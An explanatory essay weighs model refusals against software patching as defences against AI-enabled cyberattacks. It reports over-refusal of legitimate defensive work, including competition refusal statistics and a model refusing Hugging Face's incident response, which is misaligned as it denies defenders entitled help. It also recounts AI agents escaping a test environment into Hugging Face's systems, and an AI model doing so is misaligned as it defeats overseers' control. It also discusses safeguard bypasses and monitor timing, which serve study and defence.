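# Patching or refusing: which should carry the burden of cyber risk from AI models?

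## How a software flaw is found, exploited and repaired

Some errors in computer programs let an outsider read, change or shut down what the program should protect. Criminals, intelligence services, software companies and independent researchers all look for such errors. The search used to take a skilled person weeks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that does much of it alone. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the model gets a short instruction and access to a program, reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests the guesses and returns a report with a working attack.

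An AI model's developer can limit the harm by training the model to refuse to help find or exploit software flaws, or by restricting who may use it. The makers and users of the affected software can repair the flaw before an attacker exploits it. Either defence can fail, and anyone who plans for the risk has to decide which to rely on more.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a software error that lets someone do what the software should forbid. The US standards agency NIST has broader definitions, which also cover weaknesses in an organisation's procedures or internal controls. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, reproduces those definitions, but the narrower sense is the useful one for discussing repair. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that makes use of the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that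 removes the flaw.

According to IEEE, the engineers' professional association, a flaw causes harm only if an attacker is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. A patch removes the flaw, a model's refusal to help makes the attacker less able to exploit it, and a compensating control, such as isolating a machine from the network, closes the path while the flaw remains. A flaw, a capable attacker and an open path rarely come together quickly. Before Mythos Preview, at the large US firms Mosk studied, attackers exploited only about 1.4% of flaws within a month of disclosure, as far as public catalogues show.

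A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is available, so prompt updating doesn't protect against it. Mosk cites research in which such flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 days after someone detected the attack. The mean is higher probably because a minority of flaws stayed unpatched far longer.

Once a flaw becomes public, it normally gets an entry in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The catalogue has one record for each flaw, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains, and the record's identifier lets a supplier, a customer and a security firm be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign the identifiers and publish the records, ideally when the flaw is publicly disclosed. The record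 usually comes with a severity score. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains the most common score, CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10, according to Vectra AI's *CVE explained*. The score does not reflect whether anyone has exploited the flaw, which other catalogues track.

Publishing a flaw alerts users that they need to update, but also shows attackers where to look. Mosk cites earlier work reporting that attacks on a flaw could rise by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Many finders therefore report flaws privately first and publish after an agreed period, commonly 90 days. CERT/CC calls this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which it describes as gathering information from finders and coordinating how the parties concerned share it.

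### One flaw, from mistake to repair

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a file-sharing program, and a hospital runs it on a server that staff reach over the internet.

| Date | Event | What a model developer can do | What software makers and users can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2022 | A programmer introduces the flaw in an update | Offer models that review code | Review the code before release |
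| 2 June 2026 | A security researcher finds the flaw with an AI model | Give defenders access; refuse or block attackers who search for flaws | Search the code; limit what the internet can reach |
| 4 June 2026 | The researcher reports it privately to the company | Keep refusing attackers | Confirm the report and start on a patch |
| 9 July 2026 | The company finishes writing and testing the patch | Keep refusing attackers | Prepare the release |
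| 14 July 2026 | The company releases the patch and a CVE record appears | Refuse to turn the published details into an exploit | Install the patch, or isolate the server until then |
| 18 August 2026 | The hospital installs the patch | Nothing further for this flaw at this hospital | Check that the installation worked |

Patch latency is the time from a patch's release to its installation on a given system, here 35 days. Data on how fast companies release fixes do not measure it because, as Mosk acknowledges, observing a vendor's fix does not reveal whether or when users installed it. The time to exploit runs from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use by attackers, and is negative for a zero-day.

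An attacker may also be looking for the same flaw. If the attacker finds it on 10 November 2025 and uses it that day, no defender knows it exists. The time to exploit is minus 246 days, and even diligent updating would not protect the hospital. A refusal might protect it, if the attacker depends on a model that refuses. So might a compensating control that the hospital had already adopted for general reasons.

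If an attacker discovers the flaw on 20 June 2026, the company is already working on a repair. The flaw is still a zero-day and will remain one for another 24 days, but the speed of repair now matters, because the attacker would have been too late if the company had released a patch on 18 June and the hospital had installed it at once. By 24 July, an attacker may not need to search for the flaw, since the announcement and the patch reveal where it was. The hospital remains vulnerable for another 25 days only because it is slow to install the patch. On 1 September, the same exploit fails at the hospital, whichever model helped to write it, but it still works on systems that have not been updated.

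The developer can use refusals, which the model learns in training; safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch requests and answers and block some of them; and access rules, which determine who gets the most capable version. These measures affect only people who use that developer's model, and even there they are incomplete. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's own tests of attempts to get round the model's limits on cyber assistance. Refusals can also hinder defenders. The researcher of 2 June and the attacker of 10 November may send a model nearly the same request, to look for errors in this code, and a model that refused both would have delayed the report as well as the attack.

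Software makers can look for flaws before they ship. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ), advises developers to consider how to use the strongest models safely in code review before an update. Users can install patches and, until then, rely on compensating controls. NCSC NZ's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* assumes that attackers will get in, and recommends putting fewer systems on the internet, defending in several layers, monitoring for suspicious behaviour and having a plan for incidents. These controls don't require knowledge of the particular flaw, so they are the only measures the hospital itself could have had in place on 10 November.

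### What it means to carry the burden

A defence carries the burden when the risk is acceptable only as long as that defence holds. Other defences reduce the remaining risk. We can identify which defence carries the burden by imagining each one failing in turn. On 20 June no patch exists and the hospital's server is open to the internet. If the attacker needs a model's help, refusal carries the burden, even if nobody planned it, because a failed refusal would let the attacker take over the server. Had the hospital taken the server off the public internet in May, the same failure would matter much less. On 1 September the installed patch carries the burden, so a failed refusal would not let an attacker use this flaw against the hospital.

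How much risk is acceptable depends on what someone stands to lose. A hospital and a hobbyist with a photo archive can run the same program with the same flaw and reasonably want different protection.

Refusals and patches are both needed because they protect against different things, so the question is which to rely on more. A refusal applies to one developer's model, and where it works it covers every flaw, including those that nobody has found yet. A patch fixes one flaw and stops every attacker who depends on it, with or without AI. Anyone with an account could ask the strongest models for zero-days if those models did not refuse, and people who need no model could still exploit known flaws that went unpatched. Patching cannot protect every system, however. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, relays a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that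 "patching alone may not be sufficient", particularly for old systems and those at the end of their supported life.

The choice of main defence still affects what people should do. If the main defence is refusal, a new way of bypassing it is an emergency, and a developer should hold back a model with weak safeguards even if this somewhat hinders defenders. If it is repair, people should treat a backlog of uninstalled patches as the emergency, and a model does real damage when it refuses a software maker's legitimate request.

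### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out attacks on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks that experts build with flaws arranged so that one step of an attack leads to the next. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated company was small and weakly protected, and nobody was defending it. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that about a month later a newer version of Mythos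 Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted weak path. The models began with a connection to the network but no login to its domains, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in the title solved the range in every run they completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

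GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range.

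*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack on a comparable network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software but had no human or AI security team to notice the intrusion and respond. A misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the machines had only the patches available before September, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Other factors may have made the task harder than a real attack. The network had none of the old, forgotten systems that real organisations accumulate, and AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

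For the choice between refusing and patching, the most important feature of the test is that the models ran without safeguards. It therefore measures what happens once refusal has failed completely, whether because someone bypassed the safeguards, stole the model or released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The models compromised a carefully built network that nobody was monitoring. AISI's set-up had neither up-to-date patches nor an alert security team, so the result leaves open whether either would have stopped the models.

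The NCSC responded on the same day. The progress of the strongest models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", according to the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sums up the agency's advice to IT teams as reducing their exposure to the internet and patching within hours, whereas the invented hospital took 35 days to patch.

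Repair is already under strain. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release in July. Outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere suggested that hurried patching was breaking things. But the load may not keep growing. In early November Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked.

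The rise in attacks is less clear than the rise in flaws found. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements may well be compatible, because the agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access. Refusals built into OpenAI's or Anthropic's models do not stop an attacker who runs an open one, and system owners could presumably have fixed many of the known weaknesses already.

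## How models refuse cyber requests, and what this costs defenders

### What happens to a request

The model's trained behavior is the first check on a request about software security, and a set of classifiers is the second. In some cases, the developer later reviews the account that sent the request.

Refusal training rewards a model for declining requests that the developer's policy forbids and helping with those it allows. OpenAI also trains its models in simulated working environments, some of them built from records of real cyber-related use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the purpose is to teach the model to act safely as well as answer safely. An agent that can run commands may do damage in steps that never appear in its final answer. The model generalizes from its training examples to requests it has never seen, so it can refuse something harmless or help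 with something harmful.

Classifiers check the exchange separately. According to SC Media, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a two-stage check. One stage looks for signs of misuse in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and the other applies a classifier. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to pick out those about cyber or biological topics. Anything it flags goes to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations. If they suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until another check clears or blocks it.

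The user then gets an answer, a block, or a fallback, which is an answer from a weaker model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request in one of the areas they cover, the older Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is surely true for a simple question, but in a long, difficult task the user loses the ability they chose the stronger model for.

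Afterwards, the developer can look for patterns across requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify mistaken blocks. It doesn't train new models on this data. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may run a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. It can then monitor the account more closely, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban them. It can also switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most work useful to both attackers and defenders.

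Account review is necessary because a user can split an attack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts. But retaining conversations has a drawback for defenders, because a researcher who studies an unpatched flaw with a hosted model (one that runs on the model developer's computers) may leave a description of that flaw with the model developer for a month.

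### What Anthropic's classifiers should stop

A US order took Fable 5 off the market in June. Anthropic brought the model back in July and published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four categories and uses "dual use" for requests that can benefit both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
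| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; evading security software; moving stolen data out of a network; sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks on an organisation; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
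| Benign use | Secure coding; fixing simple or already identified flaws; installing patches; analysing logs; responding to incidents; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of the things on its prohibited list, such as evading security software. It blocks them anyway because attackers gain far more from the help. These classifiers don't cover some related activities, including scams that involve no malware and cheating in games, though other classifiers cover some of them.

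The classifiers often block low-risk requests because of what Anthropic calls the safety margin, which means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models. The list therefore reflects a good deal of deliberate over-blocking. It describes intended behaviour, so it isn't evidence of how often the classifiers behave as intended.

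The limits on flaw-finding are the hardest to apply. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to search their code, but it wants to withhold Fable 5's ability to find flaws that no other widely available model can find. A request to check a file for errors looks the same whether the error is obvious or so subtle that only a top expert would notice it, and nobody knows which it is until the search is over. The boundary also depends on competitors, because Anthropic has less reason to block searches for a kind of flaw once another company releases a model that can find it.

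Anthropic soon relaxed its restrictions. The system card for Fable 5.1, the September version, still restricts risky dual-use exchanges but allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The current version, Fable 5.2, still has strong cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model and that organisations doing beneficial security work can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A software maker that gets a refusal from Fable therefore needs permission to use an ability the model already has.

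### How OpenAI released a model it rates "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal set of risk rules, has a threshold called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

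Part of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. When asked to break into a widely used browser, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from limited access. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

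OpenAI's rules allowed it to release Astra because the rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, whereas the public gets it with safeguards. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that a flaw is dangerous. The monitors also block large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities unless the user belongs to a vetted group. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on these safeguards, and the company's leadership decided that they were sufficient. The full report is private because some details could help attackers, so outsiders cannot check the whole case for release.

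OpenAI planned for both malicious users and a model that does harm without being asked. Refusal training and misuse monitors address malicious users. To guard against unauthorised actions by Astra itself, OpenAI relies mainly on training it to stay within its instructions. It also uses a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause its work. This monitor runs alongside the task, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. The details here describe the September model. OpenAI has since released a successor, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

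### Why repair and attack requests look alike

To repair a flaw, a programmer first has to find it, and then usually confirms that it is real by giving the program an input that makes it fail. After writing a patch, they run the same input again to check that the program no longer fails. An attacker also needs the flaw and that input, and so can use almost everything the programmer produces before the patch.

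Defenders can often test a patch by reproducing a crash, which doesn't require a working attack. But a maintainer with forty reported crashes and time to fix five will want to know which of them would let an outsider take control. Building an exploit is sometimes the most convincing way to find out. OpenAI says it lets vetted defenders create proof-of-concept exploits because they need to validate flaws and decide which to repair first.

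Defenders' and attackers' requests still overlap after the patch is out. A security team at the hospital from the earlier example may ask a model what the patch changed in order to search the hospital's logs for signs of an attack. An attacker targeting hospitals that haven't installed the patch would ask the same thing. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits partly for this reason.

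Under Anthropic's list, the maintainer can get help fixing an identified flaw and installing the patch, but not building an exploit to show that the flaw matters. In OpenAI's evaluation, the standard Astra completed 2.4% of the proof-of-concept tasks, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for vetted defenders. In authorised test attacks, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The same model is capable of the work in both cases, so the difference shows how much the safeguards limit honest users who have not been vetted.

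Better reading of the request would not fully close this gap. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who does the work and with what authorisation. A user can claim an identity and authorisation in a message without proving them, so a developer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity, an employer or a record of earlier use.

### Why most blocked sessions are honest

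Even an accurate classifier will mostly block honest people if malicious use is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer handles one million cybersecurity sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly blocks 5% of the honest ones would block 950 malicious sessions and 49,950 honest ones.

It then blocks 950 malicious sessions and lets 50 through. It also blocks 49,950 honest sessions, which make up about 98% of the 50,900 blocked.

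In general, if *m* is the malicious share of sessions, *c* the share of malicious sessions that the classifier catches and *f* the share of honest sessions that it blocks, then

honest share of blocks = (1 − *m*)*f* / [(1 − *m*)*f* + *mc*].

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters:

| Assumption | Malicious sessions blocked | Honest sessions blocked | Honest share of blocks |
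|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950 | 49,950 | 98.1% |
| Classifier catches every malicious session | 1,000 | 49,950 | 98.0% |
| Classifier blocks 0.5% of honest sessions instead of 5% | 950 | 4,995 | 84.0% |
| 1 in 100 sessions is malicious instead of 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 83.9% |

Catching the last 50 attackers would barely change the share of blocks that fall on honest users. Cutting false blocks tenfold would let through about 45,000 more honest sessions, though five in six of the remaining blocks would still fall on honest users.

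Even when 98% of the sessions a classifier blocks are honest, it may be worth using, depending on how much a block delays an attacker. In the original example, the classifier blocks about 53 honest sessions for every malicious one. If each false block takes ten minutes to resolve, defenders lose almost nine hours for each malicious session stopped. That loss is small if the session would have led to an attack on a hospital, but the time is wasted if the attacker just switches to another model.

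The example also helps explain why developers review accounts as well as single requests. Suppose each of one million users has three sessions, with the same rates as before, and the developer acts only when the classifier flags all three. If the errors were independent, the developer would act against about 857 malicious users and 125 honest ones. The honest share would drop from 98% to about 13%.

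However, a classifier's errors on the same account are unlikely to be independent. A malware analyst sends suspicious-looking requests every day, so a classifier that is wrong about one will tend to be wrong about the next. Account review would therefore single out security professionals, while clearing a teacher who once asked an odd question. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may flag valuable defensive work.

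### Refusals in a student defence competition

Some direct evidence on honest requests comes from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect working computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single exchanges between the students and AI models. All of the requests came from a sanctioned defence exercise, so the researchers could treat every refusal as a mistake, and they counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of the exchanges.

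Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a system to resist attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents. They refused no requests about log analysis, where the wording seldom resembles an attacker's.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The overall refusal rate implies that only about 5% of requests contained such terms, so this comparison depends on roughly 120 exchanges. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted real requests by keyword and did not write matched pairs, so students who used the word "exploit" may also have been asking for riskier things.

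A further test suggests that refusals followed how close a request's meaning was to harmful content, rather than simply whether it contained forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse. A program given only whether a request contained attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One given a numerical representation of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. A defender who changes one word may still get a refusal, because a request to understand an attack remains close in meaning to a request to carry one out.

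The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who mentioned their role or authorisation, such as being on the defending "blue team", compared with 11.6% of other requests. They refused 50% of requests that contained both attack terms and a claim of authorisation. The researchers suggest that the claim marks a request as sensitive, or that it resembles the false claims people make to try to bypass refusals.

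To test whether the claim of authorisation itself caused refusals, the researchers removed it from refused requests and kept the technical content. The refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer on a second attempt what it refused on the first, and the researchers report no control that resent the same requests unchanged. Still, the result gives no sign that typing "I am authorised" helps, and it shouldn't help very much, because an attacker can type the same words.

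The refusal count also has weaknesses. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help", and they counted vague answers as refusals too. In a check of 200 answers, this method flagged 50% as refusals, while human raters flagged only 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds. But the method flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the checked answers are very unlikely to be typical of it, and we can't use them to work out how far to adjust the headline figure. The study also doesn't report whether refusals lowered a team's score.

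Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%. The study shows that safety training can obstruct honest defenders, but because all three models date from 2024, it doesn't measure how often current models do so. They may do so less often. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors, although that finding covers all sensitive subjects, not just cybersecurity. Anthropic lists malware analysis, incident response and defensive configuration, which caused many of the refusals in the competition, among the uses that its classifiers should allow. Developers can also check authorisation outside the chat. But the new models are far more capable of attacks, which gives developers a reason to block more.

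### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 showed the harm AI models can do without safeguards, and apparently also how safeguards can hinder a victim. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had removed the agents' safeguards for the test, according to Talos, Cisco's security research group.

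Cisco Talos mentions a single unreleased model, while Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. It then stopped training new models for two weeks while it added monitoring of its agents and further isolated its test environments.

No outsider had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case differs from the misuse that refusals usually address. But OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI ran those tests itself and has an obvious interest in the result. If it is right, developers have a reason to keep safeguards on wherever a capable agent might reach the internet, including inside their own laboratories.

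Cisco Talos reports that when Hugging Face asked its usual hosted model to help find out what the intruders had done, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with far fewer restrictions, delayed Hugging Face's response. Such an investigation involves the attacker's commands and code, so a safeguard might wrongly flag it as an attack.

This account is second-hand. Cisco Talos does not name the hosted model or say how long the delay lasted, and it uses the story to argue that security teams should control their own AI systems. The refusal is plausible and resembles the errors in the student competition, but one report cannot show how common the problem is. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to recover because running open-weight models is its business. The hospital in the earlier example would probably have no second model ready and nobody on duty who could set one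 up during an attack.

Cisco Talos calls this friction a "safety penalty" and argues that attackers escape it by choosing models that do not refuse. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to arrange an alternative. A team can run an open-weight model on its own machines, though this requires scarce hardware and skilled staff. It can rent a service that runs a model of its choice without adding restrictions. Or it can keep a hosted model for most work and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model under its control. With each option, refusals hinder defenders less, but the developer also loses some oversight.

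### How much can tuning and vetting fix?

Those who favour refusals can reply that these problems come from particular settings, which developers can change. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic made a comparable change in cybersecurity by allowing Fable 5.1 to search source code. Developers can also exempt vetted users from some restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised model that the company now offers to such users.

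The reply is partly right, because a crude classifier can be improved to wrongly block fewer honest users while still catching as many attackers. But a fall in fallbacks doesn't prove this has happened, since narrowing the safety margin would also reduce fallbacks, and would let more harmful requests through. And when an attacker and a defender would word a request identically, no classifier setting can help one without helping the other. Vetting can tell them apart, but only for defenders who have applied and been accepted.

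Anthropic reports that its classifiers caused a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes both justified and mistaken fallbacks (The Hacker News, 2026), so mistaken ones must have occurred in an even smaller share of sessions.

The figure is much less informative for defenders, because it covers sessions on every subject. If 2% of sessions concerned security and half of those fell back to a weaker model, they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate, which could still be below 5%. The invented classifier above also had a 5% rate, but that was a share of honest cybersecurity sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic's figure also dates from the June launch, before the company changed the safeguards, and it excludes any refusals by Fable itself, because those cause no fallback.

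A count of sessions also doesn't measure how much each interruption matters. In September Anthropic published test results for Fable 5.1 beside those for Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical work at a computer's command line. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that had reacted to tasks with no cyber content. The safeguards therefore also hinder ordinary programmers, including those who write the patches.

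The share of legitimate security sessions that end in a block or a fallback, broken down by task, would be a more useful figure for choosing between refusing and patching. Campbell and colleagues propose that developers routinely test how often a model refuses legitimate, authorised requests and how this affects the work. The task matters because a 5% rate would be a nuisance in log analysis, but in patch testing it would leave some systems exposed for longer, as maintainers are already struggling with record numbers of reported flaws.

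## How far refusals slow attackers

### What the misuse reports show

An attacker who gets a refusal can do the work by hand, look for a bypass, steal someone else's access or switch to another model. All of these take time, money or skill. They are hardest for people who need the model to do what they can't do themselves, so a refusal that only slows an experienced exploit writer may make a beginner give up.

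Nobody can count the people who gave up after a refusal, and AI developers' reports are mostly about those who didn't. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Refusals evidently failed to stop many of these users, and Anthropic banned them only after noticing what they were doing.

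Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic judges that such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates among its members had Claude search for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The refusals built into Anthropic's older models therefore didn't reliably stop amateurs. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how often refusals fail.

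In all the cyber cases, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have much stricter safeguards. Strict refusals may have deterred attackers, but there are other explanations. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos, and Fable was open to the public for little more than two months of the period. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

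A refusal can also remove the worst part of an operation without ending it. In a case outside cybersecurity, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist carried on and attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

### Repeated attempts, bans and stolen access

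A refused user can try again, so a safeguard that stops most harmful attempts may still fail against someone who makes enough of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards stop 99% of harmful attempts and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts. If the developer closes each account after 10 attempts, the chance per account is just under 10%, and the attacker will need ten or eleven accounts on average to succeed once.

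Much of the protection in this example comes from the ban, which is possible only because the developer runs the model and keeps a record of its use. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a bypass that works can reuse it. The developer therefore has to find and close the bypass as well as the account, and records help with this too. After the operations it describes, Anthropic banned accounts, added what it had learned to its detection systems and shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such record.

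Attackers have responded by stealing access. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to a hosted model, and mixed this traffic with the owners' own. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. In such cases, the usage records identify the key's owner instead of the attacker, and a ban cuts off the owner's service.

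Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic reports that all of them failed. People wouldn't go to this trouble if a free model served them equally well. But stolen keys also give attackers free computing and hide their identity, so the popularity of stolen keys doesn't prove that attackers find the open models inadequate.

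A ban also covers only one company's models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more and more of the groups OpenAI had disrupted appeared to use several models, and the 2026 report of the same name adds that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. A group could use a strict model for the harmless-looking parts of its work and a permissive one for the rest.

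### Bypasses

No leading developer claims that its safeguards always work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully robust against bypasses is probably impossible. Some bypass attempts also succeeded against Astra in OpenAI's own tests.

Anthropic aims to keep bypasses narrow or difficult to develop. A minor bypass gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful bypass gets the model to do one specific dangerous task, while a universal one works across a whole class of dangerous tasks. At the end of June 2026, nobody had reported a universal bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to report bypasses, hoping to learn of serious ones before criminals use them.

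Somebody has to find, report and fix a bypass, just as they would a software flaw, but the fix is much faster to distribute. When a developer improves the classifier on a hosted model, the change reaches every user at once, whereas the owner of each system has to install a software patch separately.

### How far behind the open models are

An attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can switch to a model with weaker ones. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can remove its refusal training, and the developer can't monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that safeguards barely impeded its testing of two leading Chinese open-weight models.

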